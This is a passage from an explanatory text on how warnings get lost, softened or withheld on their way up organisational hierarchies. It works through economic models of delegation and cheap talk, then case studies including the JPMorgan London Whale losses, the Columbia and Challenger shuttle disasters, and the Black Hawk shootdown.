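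Investigating more can help her, but it can also leave her worse off by discouraging the manager from looking for good plans. His effort benefits him only when she is uninformed, because otherwise she chooses for herself. If she becomes informed 40% of the time instead of 20%, the share of weeks in which his effort can benefit him falls from 80% to 60%, so he puts less work into his plans. Before she pays for the extra investigation, her expected payoff rises to $778 if he is still informed 90% of the time, but falls to $652 if he is informed only 60% of the time. Aghion and Tirole argued that a boss must give up some control to get initiative from a subordinate, and that even well-designed organisations leave the boss overloaded.

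They also described circumstances that give subordinates more real authority. One is urgency, because a superior with an hour to decide cannot investigate much. A superior who gets involved late has the same problem. For example, company directors who get involved only when the annual report arrives usually have to approve it because it is too late to do anything else.

Risky work changes the calculation because a bad plan can do serious harm. If the manager's favourite costs the owner $3,000 whenever their interests diverge, an uninformed approval is worth 0.7 × $1,000 − 0.3 × $3,000, or minus $200 on average. She should then refuse every plan she hasn't had time to study. However, if the cyclist bears most of the $3,000 loss instead of her, approving plans without reading them will still look sensible to her.

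### JPMorgan and the London Whale

In 2012 the American bank JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to repay their debts. Its Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, held these contracts in its Synthetic Credit Portfolio. Other traders called the man who placed many of the trades the London Whale because his positions were so large. In *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2013) reconstructed what the bank's risk reports had shown and what people did about them.

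The portfolio roughly tripled in the first quarter of 2012, from contracts on $51 billion of debt to $157 billion. The office had a limit or warning level for each of its five measures of risk. The subcommittee found that the portfolio had exceeded all five, and it counted more than 330 breaches of the office's limits and warning levels between 1 January and 30 April. That is about four per trading day, so many must have been repeated breaches of the same limit. By the spring, the portfolio was more than 1,000% over a limit on its sensitivity to small changes in the price of credit risk. Risk staff responded that the measure was unsuitable and needed replacing.

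Reports of the breaches regularly reached the traders, risk staff and managers who were supposed to receive them, both in the office and in the wider bank. The subcommittee found that they mostly ignored the breaches or ended them by raising the limit, and that nobody thoroughly reviewed the portfolio in response. The bank also reported breaches to its regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which did not follow them up either.

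#### The change of risk model

One of the five measures was value at risk, which JPMorgan set at the loss it expected a portfolio to exceed on only one trading day in twenty. In January the portfolio pushed both the office and the whole bank over their value-at-risk limits for four days in a row. The bank's most senior managers, including its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, learned of this and that the office was working on an improved model. Dimon approved a temporary increase in the bank's limit from $125 million to $140 million.

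At the end of January the office switched to the new model, and its reported value at risk fell from $132 million to $66 million, though the traders had not sold half their positions. The switch ended the breach and gave them room under the limit to add more. The bank later found that the model relied on staff to enter data by hand and had mistakes in its formulas. JPMorgan's own task force reported in a separate 2013 report that one spreadsheet divided by the sum of two rates instead of their average, which probably made the market look half as volatile as it was. In May the bank went back to the old model and restated the office's average value at risk for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

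Dimon's decision resembles the owner's uninformed approval. He had the formal authority to refuse the increase and order the office to reduce its positions, but he depended on his staff to explain why the figure was high and why it would soon come down. His approval shows that the breach had been reported to the top of the bank, but not that anyone there had examined the trades.

#### Receiving, understanding and acting

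The subcommittee's account is good evidence that people can receive information without acting on it. It is harder to say whether they failed to understand it. In late February another measure, designed to capture very large losses, indicated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year. A senior risk manager in the office understood the warning but dismissed it as "garbage". The figure's closeness to the eventual loss makes him look worse than he should, because the measure estimated an extremely unlikely loss and was not a forecast. But a result that large was a good reason to find out whether the measure or the portfolio was at fault.

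Some of the later information was also wrong. From the end of January, a new model put the value at risk at about half what the old one would have given, and traders were valuing their positions in ways that made the losses look smaller. A manager who saw only those figures in March was misinformed as well as inattentive. The January breach is a better test of the reporting line because it came before the change of model. The measure detected the breach and the chief executive heard about it within days, but the bank raised the limit and the portfolio kept growing.

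Investigators chose this case because it ended in a huge loss, and they didn't count how often other trading desks had exceeded a limit without harm. If most breaches at the bank were harmless, a busy manager had some reason to treat the next one as routine. A limit that only produces a report is therefore risky. The office's head, Ina Drew, did not order her traders to stop until 23 March, about ten weeks after the January breach. If the breach had automatically stopped them from adding to the portfolio until someone outside the office had examined it, the bank would have delayed some harmless trades, but it wouldn't have relied on a busy executive to recognise which report mattered.

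## How warnings are weakened or withheld on the way up

JPMorgan's chief executive learned of the January breach within days, through a figure that risk staff recalculated every day. A warning that starts as one person's observation is easier to lose. People may leave out part of it to be brief, soften it because they gain from doing so, or never mention it because they fear the consequences. A better reporting form helps managers who have to be brief, but it doesn't help operators who are afraid of their bosses.

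### What summaries leave out

Suppose a national contractor buys the mowing firm. An operator's report then goes through a foreman, a depot manager, a regional manager, an operations director and a deputy before it reaches the chief executive. The operator writes that the guard on mower 7 has worn thin and that he is mowing loose gravel beside a school. The foreman reports a worn guard on mower 7. The depot manager reports one mower waiting for parts, and the regional manager reports that maintenance is 98% complete. Each summary is true, and nobody is trying to mislead.

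Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, used losses of this kind to explain why firms do not grow without limit. Gordon Tullock had described similar losses in government offices, and Downs (1967), in *Inside Bureaucracy*, argued that control from the top weakens as an organisation grows. Williamson also drew on the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people copy a drawing of an owl, each working from the previous copy, and after eighteen copies the drawing was recognisably a cat.

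In the simplest version of the model, each level passes on a fraction *a* of what matters, so *aⁿ* is left after *n* levels. If, for illustration, each of the contractor's five levels passes on 90%, the chief executive receives 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Williamson's formal fraction measured how far subordinates carry out a superior's intentions, as the long quotations in van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, show. He argued informally that information going up suffers in a similar way, even when everyone has the same goals.

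The calculation assumes that every item has the same chance of getting through each level, whatever it is about and whoever has already handled it. Suppose instead that ten of the foreman's 100 items are unusual, and that he passes on 85 of the 90 routine items but only five of the unusual ones. He still passes on 90%. If everyone above him filters the same way, about 75% of the routine items reach the chief executive but only 3% of the unusual ones. A new kind of danger is likely to be among the unusual items.

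Assuming that each manager filters warnings independently can also make the loss look too large. If all five managers delete the 10% of warnings that do not fit on the standard form, the foreman deletes them first and the others have nothing left to delete. The chief executive then receives 90% of the warnings, but never the kind that does not fit on the form. A second route to her also helps if it is independent of the first. If each route delivers a given warning 59% of the time, she will receive it at least once 83% of the time, but this figure does not hold if both routes pass through the same regional manager.

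Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn concluded from a simulation that every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable. They rejected a rival model, in which good monitoring reduces errors, because a copy cannot be more faithful than its original. But a depot manager who drives out and measures the guard is making a new observation, not copying the foreman's report, so information lost in earlier reports no longer matters for that guard.

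### Softening a report on purpose

A manager may also understate a danger because he wants fewer precautions than his boss does. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) works out how much a better-informed person can credibly tell someone whose interests differ slightly from his. Economists call a message cheap talk when sending it takes no money or effort and the listener cannot verify it.

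Suppose the risk of mowing a road is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. The manager knows the risk, but the owner does not. The owner chooses a level of precaution on the same scale, and she wants it to equal the risk. The manager wants it to be lower than the risk by *b* = 1/20, because precautions slow his crew down. Each person's loss grows with the square of the gap between the chosen level and the level that person wants.

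An agent who wants the principal to slightly underestimate a risk cannot credibly report the exact figure. If she believed him, he would report a risk of 0.50 as 0.45. Once she learned to add 0.05 to his reports, he would subtract more. A vague report can be credible because he could then understate the risk only by a large amount, which he does not want to do.

Crawford and Sobel showed that the manager in effect reports only which interval the risk falls in. The owner responds to each report with the midpoint of its interval. At a cut point between two intervals, the manager must be indifferent between the two reports, so the level he would like has to lie halfway between the two midpoints. If the lower interval has length *L* and the upper one has length *R*, this requires

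*L* − *R* = 4*b* = 0.2.

If three intervals add up to 1 and each is 0.2 shorter than the one before, their lengths are 0.533, 0.333 and 0.133. With four intervals, the shortest would need a negative length, so he can use at most three reports.

| Report | True risk | Precaution the owner takes |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 0.53 | 0.27 |
| Medium | 0.53 to 0.87 | 0.70 |
| High | 0.87 to 1 | 0.93 |

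If the true risk is 0.60, the manager would like a precaution of 0.55. If he reported "low", the owner would take a precaution of 0.27, which is too little even for him, so he reports "medium". But if the risk is 0.50, he reports "low", and the owner takes about half the precautions she would want if she knew the risk. The manager reports more than half of all roads as "low" risk, and he is using the word as both of them understand it.

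Halving his bias to 1/40 allows a fourth report, and "low" then covers 40% of the scale. With a bias of 1/4 or more, nothing he says is informative. Three reports is the maximum for the original bias of 1/20. The lecture notes *Cheap Talk* give a general theorem that an equilibrium also exists for every smaller number of reports, including one in which the owner ignores him.

The model assumes that the manager already knows the risk. *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (2018) assumes instead that he must pay to find out, so he has no reason to learn more than he can credibly pass on. If information is expensive enough, the pattern of the intervals can reverse, making "high" the broadest category for this manager. Whether "low" covers most of the scale therefore depends on the assumptions, but in both models a small conflict of interest leaves the owner with a coarse report.

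### When silence is evidence

The owner can learn much more if the manager has proof, such as a photograph of a gauge that shows how many millimetres of metal remain on a guard. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* separates cheap talk from two older models, by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in which people can withhold information but cannot lie.

Suppose the reading is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10 mm, and the manager wants the owner to think the guard is thick. If the owner assumed that a guard with no photograph was average, at 5.5 mm, the manager would send every photograph showing 6 or more. She would then know that silence meant 5 or less, with an average of 3, so he would also send those showing 4 and 5. By the same reasoning he would send 3 and then 2, until silence could only mean 1 mm. Economists call this unravelling. It means the owner can treat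 a missing photograph as bad news even if no rule requires the manager to send one.

The pressure to disclose stops working if the owner cannot tell whether he took a reading, as Ronald Dye showed in 1985. Suppose he measures the guard in only 50 weeks out of 100, and each reading from 1 to 10 mm comes up five times. He hides the readings from 1 to 4, which gives her 20 silent weeks with an average of 2.5 mm and 50 with an average of 5.5. When he is silent, she would therefore expect about 4.6 mm. He has no reason to reveal anything thinner, and a guard with 1 mm left looks only slightly below average. The owner can restore the pressure by making it visible that he measured, for instance with a gauge that records when it was used. She does not need to see the reading, because a recorded measurement with no photograph is enough to show that he is withholding one.

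### Yes men and friendly supervisors

A subordinate may distort his report even if he does not care how many precautions his boss takes. In *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993), Canice Prendergast considered a boss who cannot measure the quality of advice directly and so compares it with her own impression. Rewarding agreement gives the subordinate a reason to investigate, since two people who study the same problem will tend to agree about it. But it also gives him a reason to guess what she thinks and report that instead of what he found.

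Suppose the owner has driven down a lane and puts the risk at 0.3. The operator has studied it and thinks 0.6, but he has heard about her drive, so he reports 0.4. If she gives both opinions equal weight, she settles on 0.35 instead of 0.45, and she is more confident than before because he seems to agree. If she had come back worried, he would have exaggerated the danger. Prendergast found that a firm may do better with weaker rewards, which reduce effort but make advice more honest. The owner can also ask for the operator's view before she drives down the lane. Econlib's *Inside Leviathan* describes a cruder form of the problem that Tullock saw in government offices, where supervisors without a clear measure of performance promote people for flattery, seniority and popularity.

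The manager may also protect the operator. Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) models a supervisor who sometimes finds hard evidence about an agent and can hide it but not invent it. In the inspection game, a violation was worth $1 to the operator if nobody caught it and cost him $9 if somebody did. Once the manager has seen the violation, the operator would give up to $10, the difference between those outcomes, to keep it from the owner. He could offer a favour instead of cash, such as covering a Saturday shift or keeping quiet about inspections the manager recorded without leaving his desk.

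To prevent this, the owner has to make reporting a violation worth at least $10 to the manager. If she raises the operator's penalty from $9 to $19, silence becomes worth $20 to the operator, and she has to pay the manager twice as much to report. A heavy fine can thus reduce the number of violations she hears about. But a manager who earns $20 for each reported violation has little reason to prevent the next one.

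### Fear and futility

People hesitate to pass on bad news even when they did not cause it and have nothing to gain by hiding it. In an experiment by Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser (1970), participants learned that another student had received a telephone call with good or bad news, and they had to tell him about the call. They were more likely to reveal that the news was good than that it was bad. Rosen and Tesser named this reluctance the mum effect. The recipient was not the messenger's boss, so the effect does not depend on a hierarchy, though one probably makes it stronger.

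For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 full-time employees recruited from part-time MBA classes at an American university. Thirty-four (85%) had at least once felt unable to tell their bosses about an issue they considered important. Only about half generally felt comfortable speaking up.

People most often kept quiet about the competence or performance of a colleague or boss (37.5%), followed by problems with the organisation's processes or performance (35%). Twenty per cent had kept quiet about an ethical issue or unfairness. When they explained their silence, 30% mentioned fear of being labelled, for example as a "troublemaker", 27.5% damage to relationships, 25% the belief that speaking up would change nothing, and 22.5% retaliation. Many gave several reasons. A rule against retaliation would therefore not address much of the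 silence, and people who think speaking up is futile need to see that an earlier warning changed something.

Of the 34 who had kept quiet, 26 indicated that colleagues knew about the issue and were also uncomfortable raising it. The owner may be no more likely to hear that the guards are wearing thin if ten operators know than if one does.

The participants in this small study had volunteered to talk about speaking up, so it is better evidence of why people keep quiet than of how often they do. Few of their examples concerned physical danger. Other research is consistent with the study's findings. NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence* cites a magazine survey of 845 line managers in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged people to express opinions openly. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* describes a later laboratory experiment and two surveys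 by Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan, and reports that a sense of powerlessness played a key role in employees' silence.

### The Columbia shuttle

The space shuttle Columbia took off on 16 January 2003. About 80 seconds later, a large piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. On 1 February the shuttle broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. It was the second shuttle and crew NASA had lost, after Challenger in 1986. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) reconstructs who knew about the foam and what they did.

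NASA's photo analysts noticed the strike the day after launch. None of their cameras had a clear view of the damage, so their chairman, Bob Page, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager, to get the military to photograph the wing in orbit. Two more requests came from the Debris Assessment Team, the engineers studying the impact. One went informally through a contractor's manager to Lambert Austin, who headed a shuttle engineering office. Rodney Rocha, the team's co-chairman, e-mailed the other to his superiors in the engineering directorate. That route was outside the mission's usual chain of command, and shuttle managers later described Rocha's request as an engineering wish rather than an operational need.

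On 22 January, Hale and Austin's enquiries led the military to start planning the pictures. Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, asked several managers, but not the engineers analysing the strike, whether anyone had a "requirement" for them. None of the managers knew of one, and NASA cancelled the request within 90 minutes of making it. The New York Times (2003) reported that Ham said she never learned of the requests, but the board found that Austin had told her about his and Hale's calls. She may still not have known that the Debris Assessment Team wanted the pictures.

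Ham was also concerned that turning the shuttle to face the cameras would delay its experiments, and according to notes from the time, she thought nothing could be done about any damage. Nobody in the mission's chain of command had the security clearance to know how good the military's pictures could be, and the board found no sign that anyone had tried to learn this.

#### Proving the need for evidence

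The engineers took the cancellation as an answer to their own request, though it was partly a response to Page's. One of their leaders learned that managers would seek pictures only for a "mandatory need". When the Columbia Accident Investigation Board asked team members what that meant, most shrugged. The engineers needed pictures to find out how bad the damage was, but they had to show that it was bad to get them. The board concluded that NASA had inverted the burden of proof, since an organisation doing dangerous work should have to show that an operation is safe.

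Rocha wrote an e-mail calling the refusal wrong and "bordering on irresponsible". He printed it and showed a colleague but never sent it, because he did not want to jump the chain of command. The next day someone in mission operations offered to try to get the pictures for him, and he declined because he thought managers had already made up their minds. Team members told the board they had feared ridicule from peers and managers if they pressed the point. At NASA's Langley centre, an engineer who simulated a landing with two flat tyres sent his favourable results to a wide audience and his worst ones only to his managers and a few colleagues, much as the mum effect would predict.

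#### From slides to a spoken summary

On 24 January the team presented its analysis to Don McCormack, who managed the mission's engineering support room. Its computer model had predicted damage deeper than the heat-resistant tiles were thick, but the team discounted this because the model usually overestimated damage. The model had been tested only on much smaller debris. One slide was titled "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism". Edward Tufte, an expert on presenting information, pointed out that this referred to the choice of test models. A hurried reader could easily take it to mean that the damage would be less than predicted. The foam was listed at the bottom of the slide as 640 times larger than the debris in the test data (the later estimate was 400 times). The team had considered adding a slide about the pictures it wanted, but dropped the idea.

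An hour later McCormack summarised the briefing aloud to the Mission Management Team, without the slides. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty" about the size of the foam and where it had hit, but he also told Ham that the engineers saw no safety problem. She repeated this conclusion, and nobody asked a technical question. The official minutes did not mention the foam. On 29 January a senior NASA official accepted a new offer of military pictures, but only at low priority because the team had concluded that there was no safety problem, and the pictures were never taken.

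The engineers had not warned McCormack that the shuttle would break up, so he had no such warning to suppress. They too had concluded that their analysis showed no threat to the flight, and Rocha confirmed this in writing two days later. Their doubts about that conclusion grew weaker at every step up the reporting line. The board's account contains plenty of evidence of compression and fear, but less of deliberate distortion. Ham had a reason to want the foam to be harmless, since a serious problem would have delayed the next launch, which she was due to help manage. But the day before the pictures were cancelled, she called the old argument for flying despite foam losses "lousy".

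According to CBS News, the board's chairman, Harold Gehman, told senators that even the best spy satellites might not have detected the damage. But that uncertainty was a reason to ask the military how good its pictures were, and asking would have taken NASA little effort.

### Would passing everything up help?

A manager could reply that a chief executive who received every doubt would not have time for any of them. NASA made a version of this argument during the flight. The day after the cancellation, one of its liaison officers asked the military to accept requests only through official channels. Otherwise, he wrote, a request might "spin the community up about potential problems that have not been fully vetted".

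NASA's list of critical items covered 5,396 hazards, and managers had granted 3,233 waivers for items whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew. More than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. Telling more people about a problem does not necessarily help. After a spying scandal at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory, a Brookings commentary observed that half of Washington had heard about the laboratory's weaknesses, but it was hard to find anyone responsible for them.

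The argument justifies short reports, but a short report can still include the main doubt. McCormack could have told the managers in one sentence that the engineers did not know where the foam had hit and wanted pictures to find out. The engineers could also have been told quickly who had refused the request for pictures and why, so that they could answer the actual objection.

The contractor's chief executive can also check what the summaries leave out. Suppose 1,000 reports a week come from the roadside and she reads 20, chosen at random. If her managers have dropped something important from one report in ten, she has an 88% chance of seeing at least one example. This tests the managers' filtering, but it gives her only a 2% chance of finding the one report about mower 7 and the school. To catch that report, she needs a rule that any doubt about a possible death reaches her in the words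 of the person who raised it, even if the managers in between disagree. Even then she will see only what people are willing to write down and send, which would have excluded Rocha's e-mail.

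## Why stated policy and actual practice differ

Suppose a stone from one of the contractor's mowers cuts a boy's face, and a reporter asks the chief executive whether her crews keep the drum running near people. She replies, "We do not do that." The fifty-metre rule is in the handbook, but half of her operators ignore it. She may not know this. She may know and tolerate it, because stopping costs money and no stone had hit anyone before. Or she may have arranged things so that nobody would tell her.

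The gap between policy and practice is equally wide in all three cases, but each needs a different remedy. If a chief executive does not know that people are breaking the rule, better reports would help. If she already knows, better reports would change nothing, because she will enforce the rule only when tolerating violations is worse for her than preventing them. If she has arranged not to know, she will find a way around better reports unless somebody holds her responsible for what she could have found out.

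### What a leader's denial is evidence of

"We do not do that" can be a statement about the rule, about what the speaker believes, or about what happens on the road. The handbook is enough to show that the rule exists. Showing that the speaker believes her crews follow it requires knowing who briefed her, when, and what she asked them. Showing that they do follow it requires evidence from the road, such as the drums' running logs or operators who are willing to talk. A photograph of a running drum beside a walker proves her wrong about the practice, but she may still have believed what she said.

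On its own, the chief executive's denial that her crews ignore the rule is very weak evidence that they obey it. Suppose 95% of chief executives whose crews obey the rule would deny the accusation, as would 90% of those whose crews ignore it, most of them sincerely. A listener who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the crews obey should raise that to about 51% after hearing the denial.

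The reporter would learn more by asking how she knows. If she answers that the rule is in the handbook, she has only repeated the policy. If she answers that her regional managers certify compliance every month, she has explained why she believes it, and the reporter should next ask what the managers looked at. If she answers that her staff checked 400 encounters on camera in May and found the drum running in 11, she has given evidence about the practice, which is more convincing because the number is not zero.

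### Practical drift and the Black Hawk shootdown

On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two American army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. All four aircraft belonged to the same operation, and an air force radar plane was controlling the airspace. The organisation scholar Scott Snook reconstructed the accident in *Friendly Fire* (2000).

The written orders required fighters to sweep the no-fly zone before anyone else entered it, and required aircraft to change their identification code and radio frequency at the border. By 1994 the helicopters routinely flew into part of the zone before the fighters, and they kept the same code and frequency. For about three years these habits did no harm. On the morning of the accident, the fighter pilots expected no friendly aircraft ahead of them. The helicopters did not return the code the pilots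 were checking for, and their crews could not hear the pilots on the radio. The pilots flew past to look, mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi helicopters and fired. The radar plane's crew had spoken to the helicopter crews earlier but did not warn the pilots.

Local practice slowly moves away from written procedure, a process Snook called practical drift. People write the rules for the worst day, when every group depends on every other. On ordinary days the groups hardly meet, and each finds that part of the procedure wastes its time. Each settles into a routine that suits its own work but still assumes that everyone else follows the written rules.

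The same thing could happen on a roadside verge. Suppose a litter crew must leave by 9:00 and mowing may not start until 10:00. The litter crew finds it can stay until 9:40 without meeting a mower, and the mower operator finds he can start at 9:30 without meeting a litter picker. Either habit is safe as long as the other crew follows the handbook. An auditor who checked each crew separately would find two minor breaches, but might not notice that together they could put litter pickers in the mower's path for ten minutes.

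Snook worked backwards from one disaster, so his book cannot show how often drift leads to harm. The helicopter crews' habits would have been harmless that morning if the fighter pilots had recognised the helicopters. But his account explains how leaders can be sincerely wrong about their own organisation even when nobody below them has lied.

### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

The space shuttle Challenger broke up shortly after take-off on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. Two rubber O-rings should have sealed the joint, but cold stiffens rubber, and the morning was far colder than at any earlier launch.

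In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan called what led up to the accident the normalisation of deviance. She described how engineers and managers repeatedly found that the joint was not behaving as designed. Each time, they analysed the problem, judged the risk acceptable, and used that judgement as the starting point for the next one. The designers had expected no hot gas to reach the O-rings. After the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, inspectors found that gas had eroded one of them by 0.053 inches. As more damage appeared, NASA and the rocket's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, raised the amount they considered acceptable, according to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*.

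A mower operator can reach a dangerous distance in the same way. If he lets walkers come 10% closer each season before he stops the mower, and compares each season only with the last, every change looks small. After five seasons he stops when they are about 30 metres away instead of 50.

Successful flights also led officials to treat O-ring damage as evidence of a safety margin. In tests, an O-ring failed only when engineers had cut it to a depth of one full radius. Erosion on an earlier flight had reached a third of that depth, which officials called a safety factor of three. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, Richard Feynman compared this to a new bridge that cracks a third of the way through a beam under its normal load. Such a bridge would not have a safety factor of three, because the engineers designed it not to crack at all.

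#### What the launch decision-makers did not know

On the evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended in writing that NASA not fly below 53°F (12°C), the lowest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C). Managers at NASA's Marshall centre, which ran the booster project, disputed the analysis, and one said he was appalled by the recommendation. Thiokol's managers left the conference call for half an hour and returned in favour of launching. At least two Thiokol engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, had argued against the change until they saw that nobody was listening.

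NASA reviewed each flight at numbered levels. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, was at Level III, below Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager at Level II, and Jesse Moore, the head of space flight at Level I. The Rogers Commission found that those who decided to launch did not know about the written recommendation against launching, the engineers' continuing opposition or the recent history of O-ring trouble. They also did not clearly understand another contractor's worry about ice on the launch pad.

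Aldrich and Moore had also missed an older warning. In July 1985, after damage to a backup O-ring, Marshall had placed a launch constraint on later flights, which formally barred each one unless somebody waived it. Mulloy had waived it six times in a row, and neither man knew of the constraint or the waivers.

The news could have travelled upwards by several routes. Every project had to log its flight anomalies and send them to Aldrich's office, but people had come to accept O-ring erosion as normal, so the booster project did not classify it as an anomaly and filed no reports on it. At about 11:30 that night, Mulloy and his boss, Stanley Reinartz, telephoned Aldrich. They discussed the ships that would collect the boosters from the sea but did not mention the O-rings. Marshall's director, William Lucas, heard about Thiokol's concern twice before the launch, but he was outside the launch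 chain and passed nothing on. The commission found that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the conference call.

Mulloy told the commission that everyone at NASA had known about the O-ring problem. He was partly right, because earlier readiness reviews had mentioned erosion. But Aldrich later found in the files that after early 1985 the reviews recorded only that erosion had recurred and was not of concern. Mulloy also maintained that the dispute with Thiokol was a Level III matter that his level had resolved. The commission thought the decision-makers would have been highly unlikely to launch if they had known all the facts. Several of them, who by then had strong reasons to think so, testified to the same effect.

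#### One in 100 or one in 100,000

Feynman found that estimates at NASA of the chance of losing a shuttle on a flight ranged from roughly 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. He calculated that, at the managers' figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

For failures of the main engines alone, which worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight, he collected these estimates:

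| Source of the estimate | Chance of failure per mission | Expected failures in 1,000 missions |
|---|---|---|
| Independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 | 10 to 20 |
| Engineers at Marshall | 1 in 300 | about 3 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 |

The manufacturer's engineers were more than thirty times as optimistic as those at Marshall, so an estimate may depend on an engineer's employer as well as on how closely the engineer works with the machine.

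The shuttle's flight record was too short to settle the argument. NASA had flown 24 successful missions before Challenger's last launch, and a run that long has a 79% probability even if each flight has a 1 in 100 chance of disaster. But a range safety officer, whose job is to protect people from rockets that go wrong, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought careful selection and inspection might get the rate for such rockets below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights by the time it retired the fleet in 2011, which is close to the rate the working engineers had estimated.

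Feynman suggested that the managers may have given their number to assure the government of success and keep their funding, or that they may have believed it because they and their engineers hardly communicated. He did not decide between these explanations. A reader therefore can't tell from the published figure alone whether leaders don't know the actual practice or know it and misreport it.

#### Drift or gamble?

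Vaughan came to believe that the managers had mostly followed NASA's rules. The waivers, for example, looked like violations to an outsider, but NASA had a formal procedure for granting them. She had expected to find misconduct, and much of the early press coverage had suggested that managers knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to the schedule. In her research she worked through about 122,000 pages of NASA material and 160 interviews from the commission's inquiry, according to the aviation consultancy Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, and did interviews of her own.

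Some of the testimony supports her. The commission itself found that Level III managers believed they had ample margin to fly with eroded O-rings. Boisjoly, who fought hardest against the launch, had a technical reason for thinking earlier flights were acceptable, and the night before the launch he could not quantify the danger. A Marshall manager who disputed his analysis said he would not launch over Thiokol's objection. These people do not sound as if they had calculated that a disaster was likely and decided to risk it.

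But a Marshall engineer had called leaving the joint unchanged "unacceptable" in 1977, and a 1978 memo described proper sealing as mandatory to prevent "catastrophic failure". NASA minimised the problem in briefings to management. The night before the launch, a senior Thiokol manager asked the company's head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The commission concluded that Thiokol had changed its recommendation to accommodate a major customer. NASA's paperwork is not enough to rebut this evidence, because people who privately doubted that the joint was safe would have used the same official language of acceptable risk.

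Vaughan's explanation fits the years in which eroded O-rings became ordinary better than it fits the last evening, when everyone on the call knew that the forecast was outside all flight experience and that engineers objected. Thiokol's head of engineering later said his side had slipped into trying to prove that the motor would fail, when it had always had to show that a flight was safe. NASA's managers reversed the burden of proof again before the loss of Columbia. The managers on the call probably did not think they were gambling with lives, but they chose to accept a doubt they could have removed by waiting for warmer weather. Whichever explanation is right, Moore and Aldrich did not know about the dispute, and those who did chose not to tell them.

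### Policies that leaders adopt for show

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), John Meyer and Brian Rowan gave a general reason why leaders might knowingly leave a policy unenforced. They argued that organisations adopt many formal structures because outsiders expect them, not because the structures help with the work. A school, for example, needs certified teachers and an official curriculum to look like a proper school. Head teachers would get in the way of teaching if they enforced every formal requirement, but they would lose public support if they openly abandoned the requirements. So they keep the formal structure and separate it from the work, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Such organisations avoid close inspection, which would reveal the separation, and rely on everyone's good faith.

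Suppose a county gives mowing contracts only to firms with a written fifty-metre rule. The contract brings in $200,000 a year in profit, and obeying the rule would cost $30,000. The county reads the handbook but never visits the road, so the most profitable choice is to write the rule and ignore it. A reporter who shows the firm's chief executive that her crews ignore the rule tells her nothing new. She will change the practice if the county starts to check the drum logs, or if injuries begin to cost her more than $30,000 a year.

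James Westphal and Edward Zajac studied decoupling in executive pay, where it is easier to detect than in safety because company records show both what was promised and what was done. In a 1994 study, they followed 570 of the largest American corporations over two decades. Many had adopted long-term incentive plans, which are supposed to tie a chief executive's pay to the company's later performance. A substantial number then made little or no use of the plans, particularly companies with powerful chief executives and poor past results. In a 1998 study, they found that shareholders reacted favourably to such plans even when companies did not carry them out.

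A 2001 study covered share buybacks that large American companies announced in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Some of the companies never followed through. This was more common where top executives had power over their boards, and where executives had learned, from their own experience or from contacts at other companies, that an announcement could be enough without a buyback.

A company can announce a buyback sincerely and still not carry it out. American companies don't promise to complete a buyback when they announce one, and a manager may sensibly drop the plan if the share price rises. A rising price doesn't explain the link with executives' power as easily, since it should discourage weak and powerful executives alike. The shareholders who lost out in these studies could check the purchases in the company's accounts. Cyclists have no such record to check when a policy concerns their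 safety, so decoupling should be at least as attractive there.

### Plausible deniability

In the third case, somebody has arranged for the leader not to know. Governments have written more openly about this arrangement than companies have. In June 1948, US National Security Council directive NSC 10/2 put the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) in charge of covert operations. Its definition of these operations, reproduced in the State Department's *U.S. Covert Actions and Counter-Insurgency Programs*, required officials to plan them so that the government could "plausibly disclaim any responsibility" if one came to light. The Council kept that wording in a later directive, NSC 5412/2.

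The directive was meant to deceive foreign governments and the public, but it did not require anyone to keep the president ignorant. *Alleged Assassination Plots Involving Foreign Leaders* (1975), the report of the Senate's Church Committee on American involvement in plots against leaders in five countries, traces how officials later extended the doctrine to hide decisions of the president and his senior staff. Subordinates then stopped fully informing their superiors, so that the superiors could truthfully deny knowledge, and people began to speak in euphemisms.

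#### Who authorised the plots?

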